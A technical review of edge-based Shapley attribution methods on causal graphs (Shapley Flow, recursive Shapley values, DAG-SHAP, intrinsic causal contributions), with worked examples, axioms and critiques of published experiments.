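In Shapley Flow, an edge is a channel that carries the current value of one node to another. In their formal restatement of the method, Janzing and colleagues give each node a memory slot for each of its parents. Each slot starts with a background value and then holds the last value that arrived from that parent. The node computes its own value from its slots. Updating an edge overwrites one slot, and the node at the end of the edge recomputes its value. Messages along a removed edge never arrive, so the receiving node keeps using the background value for that parent.

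Two children of the same node can therefore use different values for it at the same time. In the A, B and Y example, Y can use A's new value while B still uses the old one. A node-level intervention with recomputation can't produce this state, because it changes A for both at once.

A history is an ordered list of edge updates that takes the graph from the background run to the foreground run. An edge may appear more than once if its source node changes again after the edge's first update. A coalition is the part of a history completed so far, and its value is the output at that point. This value depends on the order of the updates, whereas in an ordinary cooperative game it depends only on the set of players. For example, if B→Y were updated before A→B, it would pass on B's old value of 0 and the output would not change.

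An OR gate illustrates why a rule has to consider several histories. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ both go from 0 to 1, and let the output be 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output also goes from 0 to 1. Removing either edge alone leaves the output at 1, so a test that removes one edge at a time would give both a credit of 0 and leave the whole change unexplained. There are two histories:

- In $[e_1,e_2]$, the first edge raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing.
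- In $[e_2,e_1]$, $e_2$ adds 1 and $e_1$ adds nothing.

Averaging gives each edge 1/2, and the credits sum to 1.

### Explanation boundaries

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg define an explanation boundary as a cut that divides the nodes into a data side $D$ and a model side $F$. All source nodes lie in $D$, the output lies in $F$, and no edge leads from $F$ back to $D$. $F$ is treated as the model, and the edges that cross the cut are its inputs.

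In the slippery-pavement example, placing the boundary just before the prediction reproduces the marginal values, which credit only the sprinkler and the wet pavement. Placing it just after the season makes everything downstream part of the model and reproduces the causes-first values, which credit only the season.

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg use the idea of a model's boundary to reinterpret the dispute over marginal and conditional value functions. Defenders of the marginal function want to be true to the model, while defenders of the conditional one want to be true to the data. On this view, both are true to a model, but they draw its boundary in different places. Even conditional values without a causal graph fit this view if the analyst adds an imputed copy of each feature and lets every original feature influence every copy.

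Larger graphs have many other boundaries, and a separate chart for each would overwhelm the reader. Edge credits can show all the boundaries in one picture, as long as each edge gets the same credit regardless of the boundary.

### The axioms, and the histories they exclude

Shapley Flow satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: for every boundary, the credits of the edges that cross it add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the foreground output minus the background output.
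- Linearity: the credits for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the credits for each model.
- Dummy: an edge that never changes the output, in any allowed coalition, gets 0.
- Boundary consistency: if an edge crosses two boundaries, it gets the same credit under both.

The first three axioms adapt Shapley's. The fourth is new, and it rules out some histories because $F$ is a black box, so any message that crosses the boundary reaches the output at once. If the boundary moves and a node leaves the black box, this creates states in which only some of that node's messages have arrived.

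Wang, Wiens and Lundberg demonstrate the problem with four edges. Edge $d$ enters node M, which sends its value to the output along edges $b$ and $c$. Edge $a$ brings in a separate input. Edges $b$ and $c$ can carry M's new value only after $d$ has delivered it, so there are eight possible histories. Their game for this graph is abstract, but a simple function has the same effect. Let all values change from 0 to 1, and let the output be 1 only if $a$'s message is 1 and M's two messages differ.

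With M on the data side, $a$ adds 1 in the histories $[d,b,a,c]$ and $[d,c,a,b]$, because it arrives when just one of M's messages has changed. It adds nothing in the other six, so its average credit is 1/4. With M on the model side, both of M's messages change together, so $a$ never has any effect and gets 0. The edge's credit therefore depends on which side M is on, even though the system is the same.

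The solution is to drop the four histories in which $a$ comes after $d$ but before M has finished sending. The remaining four are $[a,d,b,c]$, $[a,d,c,b]$, $[d,b,c,a]$ and $[d,c,b,a]$. In all of these, $a$ adds 0, so the two boundaries agree. This amounts to a rule that a node that receives a new value must pass it along all its outgoing edges before anything else happens upstream. Depth-first search produces exactly the histories that follow this rule.

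Efficiency and boundary consistency together imply flow conservation. Two boundaries can differ only in whether an internal node is on the model side or the data side. The node's incoming edges then cross one boundary, its outgoing edges cross the other, and all other crossing edges are the same. By efficiency, the credits on the edges crossing each boundary add up to the total change in output. By boundary consistency, the shared edges have the same credits under both. The credit entering the node must therefore equal the credit leaving it.

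### The depth-first algorithm

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Add one new source node with an edge to each original source, and set every stored value to its background value.
2. Choose an order for the outgoing edges of each node as the search reaches it.
3. Starting from the new source, follow the first edge. Pass the current value along it and let the receiving node recompute.
4. Continue along that node's first outgoing edge, and so on until the search reaches the output.
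5. Measure how much the output changed when this last message arrived. Credit the change to every edge on the path just followed.
6. Go back to the most recent node that still has an edge to follow, and take its next edge. Repeat until the search has followed every path.
7. Repeat the whole search for all possible edge orders and average the credits.

The search visits a node with several parents several times. On each visit, the node recomputes its value using the newest value from the parent that the search came from, then passes the result on. By the end of the search, every node has reached its foreground value, so the recorded changes add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.

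Written as a formula, the credit of a path $p$ is

$$\tilde\phi(p)=\frac{1}{|\Pi_{\text{dfs}}|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{dfs}}}\left[\tilde\nu(\{q:\pi(q)\le\pi(p)\})-\tilde\nu(\{q:\pi(q)<\pi(p)\})\right]$$

Here $\Pi_{\text{dfs}}$ contains every order in which a depth-first search can find the paths, and $\pi(p)$ is the position of path $p$ in one such order. The function $\tilde\nu$ gives the output after the search has followed the listed paths in the order $\pi$. The bracket is therefore the change in output when the search completes $p$. The credit of an edge is the sum over all paths that contain it:

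$$\phi(e)=\sum_{p\,\ni\,e}\tilde\phi(p)$$

This is the Shapley formula with paths as the players and a restricted set of joining orders. If two sources each have two paths to the output, the four paths have 24 possible orders, but only 8 are depth-first, because a depth-first order keeps the two paths from each source next to each other.

The number of orders still grows very quickly, so in practice analysts sample them at random. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg used 10,000 orders in their experiments. *Understanding the European energy crisis through structural causal models* (2025) applies the method to a causal graph of energy data and averages over background samples as well as edge orders.

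### The edge credits for A, B and Y

In the three-node example, with $B=2A$ and $Y=A+B$, the search starts at A, which has two outgoing edges and therefore two possible orders:

- If A→Y comes first, Y goes from 0 to 1. The search then follows A→B, which raises B to 2, and B→Y, which raises Y from 1 to 3.
- If A→B comes first, B goes to 2 and B→Y raises Y from 0 to 2. A→Y then raises it from 2 to 3.

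The path A→Y gets 1 and the path A→B→Y gets 2 in both cases. The edge credits are 1 for A→Y, 2 for A→B and 2 for B→Y.

| Boundary | Edges that cross it | Credit for A and B at this boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Just after A | A→Y (1), A→B (2) | (3, 0) |
| Just before Y | A→Y (1), B→Y (2) | (1, 2) |

The two rows reproduce the causes-first and marginal results from the same three numbers. The symmetric causal values, (2, 1), match neither row because they average over interventions that Shapley Flow treats separately.

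Edge credits also differ between the two graphs that gave the same marginal game. If B rises to 2 independently of A, the edge A→B and its credit disappear, and the total for A's outgoing edges falls from 3 to 1.

Adding the input X, with $A=X$, creates a new edge X→A with a credit of 3 and doesn't change the other credits. The same addition cut A's credit from 2 to 7/6 under the symmetric causal values. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg ran a similar check on a chain of four features, each a copy of the one before, with a model that used only the last. Marginal values credited only the last feature, while causes-first values credited only the first. Shapley Flow gave the full credit to every edge of the chain.

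The order matters when the output is $A\times B$ instead of $A+B$. If A→Y comes first, the output stays at 0 because B is still 0, and the path through B then raises it to 2. If the path through B comes first, it has no effect, and A→Y then adds 2. Each path gets 1 on average, so all three edges have a credit of 1. The credits on the edges into the output still sum to 2, and B still passes on as much credit as it receives.

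A node's total in Shapley Flow is the sum of the credit on its outgoing edges, and these totals can add up to more than the change in the output. In the original example, A's total is 3 and B's is 2, which makes 5, although the output changed by only 3. The 2 that passes through B appears in both totals because it left A first. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* therefore counts Shapley Flow among the methods that violate efficiency. That is correct if one reads the node totals as shares of the output, but Shapley Flow doesn't guarantee that they can be read that way. To divide the output into shares, one has to pick a boundary and use only the edges that cross it.

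### Why the solution is unique

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg prove that Shapley Flow is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Their argument adapts a standard proof for the Shapley value. They begin with games whose payoff is 1 if the coalition starts with a particular list of updates and 0 otherwise. Only the last edge in the list can change the payoff, because the coalition forms in order and the payoff stays 0 until that edge is added. The dummy axiom therefore gives every other boundary edge 0 credit, and efficiency then fixes the credit of the last one. Every other game is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines its credits.

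It remains to prove that the depth-first rule satisfies the axioms. The main step starts with a boundary just after the source and moves nodes across it one at a time. When a node crosses, its outgoing edges become separate players. Depth-first search always activates these edges together, with no upstream update in between, so the total effect of edges further up stays the same, and so do their credits.

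The proof never uses a symmetry axiom. Shapley needed one because in his simple games a whole set of players is jointly responsible for the payoff, which must be divided equally among them. With ordered lists, one edge is always last, so no such division is needed. Equal treatment still enters through a definition. For games in which the final payoff depends on the history, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg define the total to be divided as a plain average over all allowed histories. An analyst who wanted to weight some histories more than others would have to change this definition. The uniqueness result therefore depends on equal weights and on boundary consistency, which someone interested in only one boundary has little reason to demand.

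### SHAP, asymmetric values and Owen values as special cases

Shapley Flow reduces to three older methods on particular graphs. If the graph is flat, meaning that each feature has a single edge to the model and no links to other features, every order of the edges is depth-first, so the edge credits equal the marginal Shapley values that SHAP assigns to the features.

If the causal graph contains all dependencies among the features, Shapley Flow gives the source nodes the same credit as asymmetric Shapley values do. A boundary just after the sources treats everything downstream as part of the model, as do feature orderings that place causes before their effects.

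The match has an exception that Wang, Wiens and Lundberg don't mention. Suppose two sources S and T go from 0 to 1, C copies S, and the output is $C\times T$. The causes-first rule allows three orders of S, C and T, and S comes before T in two of them. Whichever source joins later completes the product, so S gets 1/3 and T gets 2/3 if the three orders count equally. Shapley Flow gives each source 1/2, because it considers the sources in both orders equally often. The match is exact only if the asymmetric weights also give both orders of the sources equal weight.

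If the graph is a tree, the edges into its leaves receive Owen values, which are Shapley values restricted to orders in which the members of each group join one after another. The branches of the tree define the groups, and depth-first search keeps each group together because it finishes one branch before starting the next.

### Noise and intermediate nodes

In these examples, the parents of an intermediate node determine its value completely, which is rarely true of real features. A person's blood pressure, for example, depends on age but also on many things outside the graph. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* argues against flow conservation because it lets intermediate nodes pass on only what they inherit, so a feature gets no credit for the part of its value that its parents don't explain.

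Janzing and colleagues make the related point that Shapley Flow assumes only source nodes are random. For a general causal model, the analyst therefore has to add a noise node for each feature, with an edge to that feature. The flow out of the feature is then the flow from its parents plus the flow from its noise node. With a boundary just after the noise nodes, the calculation becomes an ordinary Shapley value with the noise terms as players. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg added noise nodes in their experiments on real data, so the objection applies to graphs without these nodes but not to the method as they used it. Adding the nodes requires estimating the noise in each individual case. For continuous features, they used the actual value minus the value predicted from the parents. For categorical features, they sampled noise values that could have produced the observed category and averaged the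 resulting credits.

### Tests on linear models

The main quantitative test compares four methods on linear models, using two data sets. The first is synthetic and comes from random graphs with 10 nodes, where each possible edge is present with probability 0.5 and edge weights follow a standard normal distribution. The second has 18 demographic and laboratory measurements for 9,932 people from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey.

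Wang, Wiens and Lundberg define the direct effect of feature $i$ as $w_i(x_i-x_i')$, its weight in the model times its change from background to foreground. They define the "indirect" effect as the change in output when an intervention moves the feature from its background to its foreground value. This includes the direct effect, so "total effect" would be a clearer name. For A in the small example, the direct effect would be 1 and the "indirect" effect would be 3. The table gives the mean absolute error over 1,000 test examples and all nodes.

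| Method | Direct, nutrition | Direct, synthetic | Indirect, nutrition | Indirect, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Shapley Flow makes no errors, but this is limited evidence for the method because the test uses a linear model. In a linear model, each edge adds the same amount wherever it comes in the order, and Wang, Wiens and Lundberg note that a single sampled order gives the exact answer. The test, which they call a sanity check, therefore doesn't assess the averaging over orders, the part of the method that is hard to justify. It checks that the edge credits agree with two definitions and that the code works.

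Other methods would also have passed the test. Singal and Michailidis (2024) observe in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* that path coefficients, path-specific effects and natural direct and indirect effects all give the same decomposition when the equations are linear. Their alternative to Shapley Flow for crediting edges, the recursive Shapley value, gives it too. The three baselines in the table were also at a disadvantage because each produces one score per feature, while the test requires two different quantities.

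### The nutrition case study

To test Shapley Flow on a nonlinear model, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg trained an ensemble of 100 decision trees on the nutrition data to predict survival. They drew the causal graph by hand and describe it as an oversimplification that serves only as an illustration. Age, race and sex are sources, poverty depends on all three, and the health measurements depend on these four. Extra nodes group related measurements, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure.

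One example compares a 40-year-old with a background person aged 35. A positive credit means a higher predicted risk of death. The marginal method gives age a credit of 0.10, and the asymmetric method gives it 0.16. The edge credits explain the difference. Part of age's effect passes through blood pressure, and the marginal method ignores that part.

The conditional method gives age −0.26, as if the extra five years had protected this person, although older people in the data die earlier. The credit is negative because, when serum magnesium joins before age, this person's magnesium level suggests an age above 40. Setting age to its true value then lowers the expected age and, with it, the predicted risk. A second comparison, averaged over 100 background people with a mean age of 50, has the same problem in the other direction. The conditional method gives a 51-year-old 0.23 for age, while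 the marginal and asymmetric methods give −0.07 and −0.08.

For serum protein, the marginal credit is −0.09 and the asymmetric credit is 0, because the asymmetric method assigns the credit to an upstream node for blood protein. The asymmetric values alone don't show that changing serum protein could affect the prediction. Shapley Flow shows both the link into serum protein and the link from it to the model.

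Edge credits can also reveal opposing effects that partly cancel out in a single score per feature. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg averaged the credits over 1,000 people in census data like the data Frye and colleagues used. The older methods ranked the features similarly. The edge credits showed that age and sex each had direct and indirect effects of opposite sign.

These cases are a good argument for looking at edges, but they cannot be used to establish that the edge credits are right, because nobody knows the true credits and a different graph would have given different ones. The comparison with asymmetric values is also not independent of Shapley Flow. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg found no public implementation of the asymmetric method, so they took its values from the source credits that Shapley Flow had calculated.

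### Complete graphs, complex graphs and neural networks

Shapley Flow needs a complete causal graph and a function for every node in it. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg defend this requirement by arguing that fields such as healthcare have many well-established causal relationships, that methods for estimating graphs are improving, and that older methods also make causal assumptions but leave them unstated. The last point is the strongest, since computing marginal Shapley values amounts to assuming a flat graph, but it does not make the right graph easier to find. Five years later, *cc-Shapley* still lists a known causal graph as an assumption shared by much of the field, and notes that obtaining one often takes expert knowledge.

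The Shapley Flow paper leaves open whether the method can work with a partly known graph, how to explore the credits when the graph is complex, and whether the credits can help select features. Its figures for the real data show only the ten edges with the largest credits.

A neural network's computation graph is known exactly, including the function at every node, and a forward pass without random steps needs no noise nodes. But the algorithm follows every path, and the number of paths in a transformer grows exponentially with its depth.

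Wang, Wiens and Lundberg developed Shapley Flow for the causal structure among a model's inputs, not for the inside of a neural network. They distinguish it from two earlier methods, conductance and DeepLIFT, which were built to explain a network's internal nodes and which, in their view, implicitly assume linearity and continuity. Conductance scores a hidden unit by how much of the inputs' credit passes through it, and DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference run back through the layers. Shapley Flow accepts discrete variables and functions without derivatives, and it treats the model as a black box unless the analyst chooses to open it.

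Shapley Flow accepts any computation graph, and Wang, Wiens and Lundberg point out that the model node can be expanded into a graph of its own. By boundary consistency, this expansion leaves all credits upstream of the model unchanged. They did not try it on a neural network, but their definitions imply that in the IOI circuit, a signal passing from a Duplicate Token head through an S-Inhibition head to a Name Mover would leave credit on every edge on its path. The early heads would therefore not lose their credit to the Name Movers, nor would the Name Movers lose theirs to the prompt.

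## Recursive Shapley values and edge interventions

In 2021, the year Shapley Flow appeared, Singal, Michailidis and Ng published the recursive Shapley value, which also credits edges. Singal and Michailidis extended it to systems with noise in 2024. Like Shapley Flow, it conserves flow and has a uniqueness proof of its own, but the two methods can give different credits. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* introduces a third method, DAG-SHAP, which drops flow conservation so that an intermediate node can receive credit for what it adds itself.

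### Dividing credit from the top down

In the recursive method, an active edge passes on the current value of the node it leaves, and an inactive edge passes on that node's background value. As in Shapley Flow, an extra node 0 has an edge to every source, and activating one of these edges sets that source to its foreground value.

Singal and Michailidis introduce the method with a linear example. The source $X_1$ goes from 0 to 1, and the other nodes follow the equations

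$$X_2=2X_1,\qquad X_3=3X_1,\qquad Y=5X_1+X_2+X_3$$

The output $Y$ therefore goes from 0 to 10. The method divides the 10 units as follows:

1. $X_1$ is the only source, so it receives all 10.
2. The three edges leaving $X_1$ become the players in a game. The value of a coalition is the credit $X_1$ would have received if only those edges had been active. Alone, the edge to $X_2$ is worth 2, the edge to $Y$ is worth 5 and the edge to $X_3$ is worth 3. These amounts add up in every combination, so they are also the Shapley values.
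3. $X_2$ and $X_3$ have one outgoing edge each, so they pass on their 2 and 3 in full.

In general, let $E_j$ be the set of edges leaving node $j$, and let $\pi_{ij}(S)$ be the credit on the edge $i\to j$ when only the edges in $S\subseteq E_j$ can carry $j$'s new value onward. The game at node $j$ is

$$v_j(S)=\sum_{i\in pa(j)}\pi_{ij}(S)$$

and the credit of the edge $j\to k$ is its ordinary Shapley value in this game:

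$$\pi_{jk}=\sum_{S\subseteq E_j\setminus\{jk\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|E_j|-|S|-1)!}{|E_j|!}\left[v_j(S\cup\{jk\})-v_j(S)\right]$$

The recursion comes from the first formula. Finding $v_j(S)$ requires recalculating the credits of $j$'s incoming edges in a graph where some of $j$'s outgoing edges are inactive. Those credits depend on the games at $j$'s parents, and so on up to node 0, where the value of a coalition is the output.

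### Four axioms, applied node by node

The recursive Shapley value satisfies four axioms:

- Flow conservation: the edges leaving node 0 share the whole change in output, and the credit entering each internal node equals the credit leaving it.
- Flow symmetry: if two edges leaving a node add the same amount to every set of that node's other outgoing edges, they get the same credit.
- Flow nullity: an edge that never changes the credit of the node it leaves gets 0.
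- Flow linearity: if one adds two games at a node, each edge's credit is the sum of its credits in the two.

Singal and Michailidis prove that no other rule satisfies all four. The proof applies Shapley's original theorem separately at every node. The only extra step is to show that a node with no active outgoing edges receives no credit, so the credit divided among a node's outgoing edges equals the credit the node received.

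The theorem takes the games $v_j$ as given. Applying the same four axioms to a different game at each node, for example one based directly on the output, could give a different answer.

### Linear models and paths

For linear equations the recursion reduces to a product. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in $X_j$ between the two runs, $a_{jk}$ the weight of the edge $j\to k$, and $T_k$ the total effect on the output of raising $X_k$ by one unit, with $T_Y=1$. Then

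$$\pi_{jk}=\Delta_j\,a_{jk}\,T_k$$

In the example, the edge from $X_1$ to $X_2$ gets $1\times2\times1=2$. This is the method of path coefficients, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1918. It multiplies the weights along each path, then adds the products for paths that share an edge. Noise with mean zero does not change the result.

With nonlinear equations, the weights no longer settle the matter. The general formula still uses paths, but in a more complicated way:

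$$\pi_{ij}=\sum_{W}\sum_{E_W}\kappa_W(E_W)\sum_{V}(-1)^{|W|-|V|}\,y(E_W\cup V)$$

Here $W$ runs over all paths from node 0 to $i$, each extended by the edge $i\to j$, and $|W|$ is the number of edges on the extended path. The nodes on the path also have other outgoing edges, which Singal and Michailidis call sister edges. $E_W$ is the set of active sister edges, and $\kappa_W$ is the product of the ordinary Shapley weights at each node. $V$ runs over all subsets of the edges on the path, and $y$ is the output when the edges in $E_W$ and $V$ are active, along with every edge that starts at a node off the path.

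The alternating signs isolate the part of the output that appears only when all the edges of the path are active together. For a path of two edges, the inner sum is the output with both active, minus the output with only the first, minus the output with only the second, plus the output with neither. The method averages this sum over different settings of the sister edges, whereas path-specific effects use only one setting, with all other edges inactive.

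Singal and Michailidis illustrate the difference with invented equations for income, in which race and sex change together while age stays at 40. The probability of a high income rises by 0.43. The recursive credits add up to this change, but the path-specific effects add up to 0.54. About 90% of the recursive credit goes to the direct edges from race and sex to income. When they remove the direct influence from the equations, those two edges get 0, and the remaining effect of 0.05 passes through education (0.04) and working hours (0.01). This is a reasonable check because they wrote the equations and knew which edges had no effect.

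Their other numerical test uses a fully connected layered graph, the paper's closest example to a neural network. Every node multiplies the values of all its parents, and every source changes from 0 to 1. With $M$ nodes per layer, the exact credit is $1/M$ for each edge into the output and $1/M^2$ for each edge between layers. Random sampling recovered the known value for an edge into the output without bias, though estimating one edge in a graph of five layers of seven nodes took about seven hours. The test checks the estimator but can't show that the recursive credits are better than Shapley Flow's. The nodes in each layer are interchangeable, so any rule that conserves flow and treats equal nodes equally would give the same numbers.

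### Where the two flow methods disagree

Both flow methods give each edge a single credit, and the credits across any cut add up to the total change. They give the same credits in the linear example (2, 5 and 3) and on any tree in which every node has one parent. Singal and Michailidis mainly compare their method with older ideas about causation, so the following example, constructed from the two definitions, shows how their method differs from Shapley Flow.

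Two sources, S and T, both change from 0 to 1. They feed a node $M=S+T$, which changes from 0 to 2. M sends its value to the output Y directly and through a relay N, which copies it. Y is 1 if the direct message is at least 1 and the relayed message is at least 2, and 0 otherwise.

Shapley Flow follows one source at a time. The first source raises M to 1, and M passes this value along both of its edges. The output stays at 0 because the message relayed through N is only 1. The second source then raises M to 2. The direct message was already large enough, so the output changes only when the new value arrives through N. The path through N therefore gets the credit in every order.

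The recursive method sets up a game between the two edges leaving M. If only M→Y is active, the relayed message and the output both stay at 0, so M receives nothing. M also receives nothing if only M→N is active. If both are active, M receives 1. The two edges are interchangeable in this game, so each gets 1/2.

| Edge | Shapley Flow | Recursive Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| S→M | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| T→M | 1/2 | 1/2 |
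| M→Y | 0 | 1/2 |
| M→N | 1 | 1/2 |
| N→Y | 1 | 1/2 |

The example also explains how both uniqueness theorems can be true. M→Y never changes the output in the histories Shapley Flow allows, so Shapley Flow's dummy axiom requires that edge to get a credit of 0. The recursive method's symmetry axiom requires the two edges leaving M to get equal credit. No rule can satisfy both requirements here, because flow conservation makes those two credits add up to 1. Each theorem shows that its rule is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, and the two lists use different notions of what an edge contributes.

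The recursive answer seems better for finding circuits in this case. Cutting M→Y returns the output to 0, so the edge is necessary and a score of 0 would be misleading. But Shapley Flow, unlike the recursive credits, reflects that one source is enough to satisfy the direct condition, while the relayed condition needs both.

### A cause that never acts

Singal and Michailidis also discuss a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Either rock would shatter it, but Suzy's gets there first. Path-specific effects give each thrower a credit of 1, or 2 in total for one broken bottle, while the recursive Shapley value gives each 1/2.

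A more detailed graph adds the nodes "Suzy hits" and "Billy hits", with an edge from the first to the second because Suzy's hit prevents Billy's. Each thrower still gets 1/2. Singal and Michailidis count this as an advantage because the two graphs give the same outcome for every combination of throws. Readers who think Suzy alone broke the bottle may disagree.

Applying the definition to the edges of the detailed graph gives 3/4 to the edge from "Suzy hits" to the bottle, 1/4 to the edge from "Billy hits" to the bottle, and −1/4 to the edge by which Suzy's hit prevents Billy's. Shapley Flow gives the same numbers. The edge from "Billy hits" gets credit even though it carries the same value in the background and foreground runs, since Billy's rock doesn't hit in either. The Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit are somewhat similar, because they do much of their copying only when other heads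 fail to.

### DAG-SHAP and the node's own contribution

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* argues that flow conservation gives a feature no credit for what it adds to its parents' influence, and proposes DAG-SHAP to address this.

The players in DAG-SHAP are single edges. When an edge joins the coalition, an edge intervention fixes the message on it to the parent's value in the case to explain. All other edges keep carrying whatever value their parent currently has. Writing $U(S)$ for the expected output after interventions on the edges in $S$, the credit of edge $e$ is

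$$\Psi(e)=\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\left[U(P_e^{\pi}\cup\{e\})-U(P_e^{\pi})\right]$$

$\Pi$ contains all topological orders of the edges, in which every edge into a node comes before every edge out of it. $P_e^{\pi}$ is the set of edges before $e$ in the order $\pi$. A feature's credit is the sum of the credits of its outgoing edges.

The A, B and Y example needs noise to show the effect. Let $B=2A+N_B$ and $Y=A+B$, where A and the noise $N_B$ both average 0. In the case to explain, both equal 1, so B is 3 and Y is 4. Fixing the edge A→B raises the expected value of B, and therefore of Y, by 2. Fixing A→Y adds 1. Fixing B→Y then replaces B's expected value of 2 with its actual value of 3, which adds 1. A gets 3 in total and B gets 1, which equals its own noise.

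The paper judges methods by four properties, which it states in words:

- Causality: credit depends on the effects of interventions, not on correlations.
- Efficiency: the credits of all features add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.
- Externality: the method evaluates a feature in coalitions that include its descendants, so that the feature can share in what they achieve together.
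- Exogeneity: a feature gets credit only for its own influence, not for what it inherits.

Causes-first rules fail externality because a parent always joins before its children. DAG-SHAP avoids this by ordering edges instead of nodes. A→B must come before B→Y, but A→Y can come after both, so A can get credit for an interaction with B.

The paper's table of seven competing methods marks both flow methods as failing efficiency and exogeneity. The efficiency failure applies only to their node totals. The table also marks the recursive Shapley value as failing externality, on the grounds that it handles parents before their descendants. This last mark is doubtful. Suppose $X_2=X_1$ and $Y=X_1X_2$, with $X_1$ going from 0 to 1. Singal and Michailidis show that the direct edge from $X_1$ to $Y$ gets 1/2. It gets this credit only because the method includes the case where the edge through $X_2$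 is already active, which is the kind of cooperation that externality requires.

### Experiments with a built-in answer

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* compares DAG-SHAP with four older methods on three data sets. The synthetic one has two independent sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two features that depend on them, $X_3=X_1+X_2+N_3$ and $X_4=X_1+X_2+N_4$. The sources and the noise terms $N_3$ and $N_4$ are uniform between 0 and 10, and the target is $Y=X_1X_3+X_2X_4$. The real data sets are the census data and Griliches76, a set of young men's wages from the United States. For each, the researchers trained a neural network and a boosted decision tree model.

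To get a benchmark, they split each feature that has several outgoing edges into copies with one edge each. They then calculated asymmetric causal values for the copies and summed them for each original feature. The table shows the mean absolute difference from this benchmark.

| Data and model | DAG-SHAP | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, network | 6.84 | 19.80 | 31.02 | 58.75 | 78.92 |
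| Synthetic, trees | 4.21 | 21.30 | 32.15 | 33.98 | 94.09 |
| Census, network | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Census, trees | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 0.52 | 2.11 |
| Wages, network | 0.08 | 0.27 | 2.44 | 0.52 | 1.76 |
| Wages, trees | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

DAG-SHAP comes closest to the benchmark every time, but this is almost inevitable because the benchmark is almost the same calculation on a redrawn graph. Once every copy has one outgoing edge, ordering the copies is the same as ordering the edges, and intervening on a copy is the same as intervening on its edge. The results show that the sampling works and that the older methods measure something else, but they are not independent evidence that DAG-SHAP's credits are right.

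The researchers left out both flow methods because every feature in these data sets has an influence of its own. But Wang, Wiens and Lundberg had already handled such features by adding noise nodes, so the researchers could have included Shapley Flow in the comparison.

### Is DAG-SHAP the only method with all four properties?

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* claims that DAG-SHAP is the only rule with all four properties. It proves that DAG-SHAP has them but does not prove that no other rule does. It supports that part of the claim by comparing DAG-SHAP with seven other rules.

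The proofs suggest that many other rules satisfy all four properties. Efficiency holds within each topological order, because the contributions in any one order add up to the whole difference. The arguments for causality and exogeneity also work order by order, and externality needs only some weight on the orders in which a feature's edge follows those of its descendants. An analyst could therefore change the credits by giving some topological orders twice the weight of others and still keep all four properties.

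Another kind of counterexample is ordinary Shapley values with the noise terms as players, which Shapley Flow gives at a boundary just after the noise nodes. In the noisy A, B and Y example, they again give 3 to A and 1 to B. The credits come from interventions and add up to the total, each feature gets only what it adds itself, and the players join in every order, so this rule appears to meet all four requirements. DAG-SHAP has a practical advantage over it because it needs only the causal graph and the distribution of the features, not the noise in each individual case.

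### Intrinsic causal contributions

The seven rival methods also don't include intrinsic causal contribution, the method most concerned with what a node itself adds. Janzing and colleagues explain it with three trains. A delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay is only the part that B added, not the time that C would have saved if B had been punctual, because B may have inherited its whole delay from A.

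To separate the two, they substitute the equations into one another until the target depends only on noise terms, $X_n=F_n(N_1,\dots,N_n)$. They then measure how much uncertainty about the target remains once the noise terms in a set $T$ are known, and use the negative of that as the value function:

$$\nu(T)=-\psi(X_n\mid N_T)$$

The uncertainty $\psi$ can be variance or, for discrete targets, entropy. Averaging over orders gives Shapley values that add up to the target's total uncertainty. In the noisy example, $Y=3N_A+N_B$. If both noise terms have variance 1, Y has variance 10, of which A contributes 9 and B contributes 1.

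Experimenters usually can't set a noise term directly, so Janzing and colleagues describe a "structure-preserving" intervention. The experimenter observes a node's parents, draws a new noise value at random and sets the node to the value its equation gives. The node still responds to its parents as before, and the joint distribution of the observed variables doesn't change.

Shapley Flow with noise nodes and the intrinsic contribution have the same players, but Shapley Flow divides the change in output for one case, while the intrinsic contribution divides uncertainty over the whole distribution. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* cites this difference in aim and the need to identify the noise as its reasons for not comparing the two methods.

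A node's intrinsic contribution also depends on which ancestors are in the graph. In a chain $X\to Y\to Z$ where Y is a copy of X, Y's contribution to Z is 0. If an analyst leaves X out, the variation from X becomes Y's own noise, and Y gets the credit. Janzing and colleagues accept this as part of what "intrinsic" means and compare it to crediting one author of a shared document with sections that earlier authors wrote.

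### Networks without noise

The objection about exogenous influence mostly does not apply inside a neural network, because a deterministic forward pass has no noise and a head's weights and biases are the same in the background and foreground runs. The flow methods assume that only sources introduce change. This assumption is restrictive for census data, but it holds for such a network unless the analyst's graph omits some of the inputs or starts partway through the layers.

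DAG-SHAP, by contrast, loses most of its usefulness. The results below come from applying its definition to the original noise-free example, where $B=2A$ and A is almost always 0, and to the version whose output is the product of A and B.

| Output | Method | A→Y | A→B | B→Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A+B$ | Both flow methods | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $A+B$ | DAG-SHAP | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $A\times B$ | Both flow methods | 1 | 1 | 1 |
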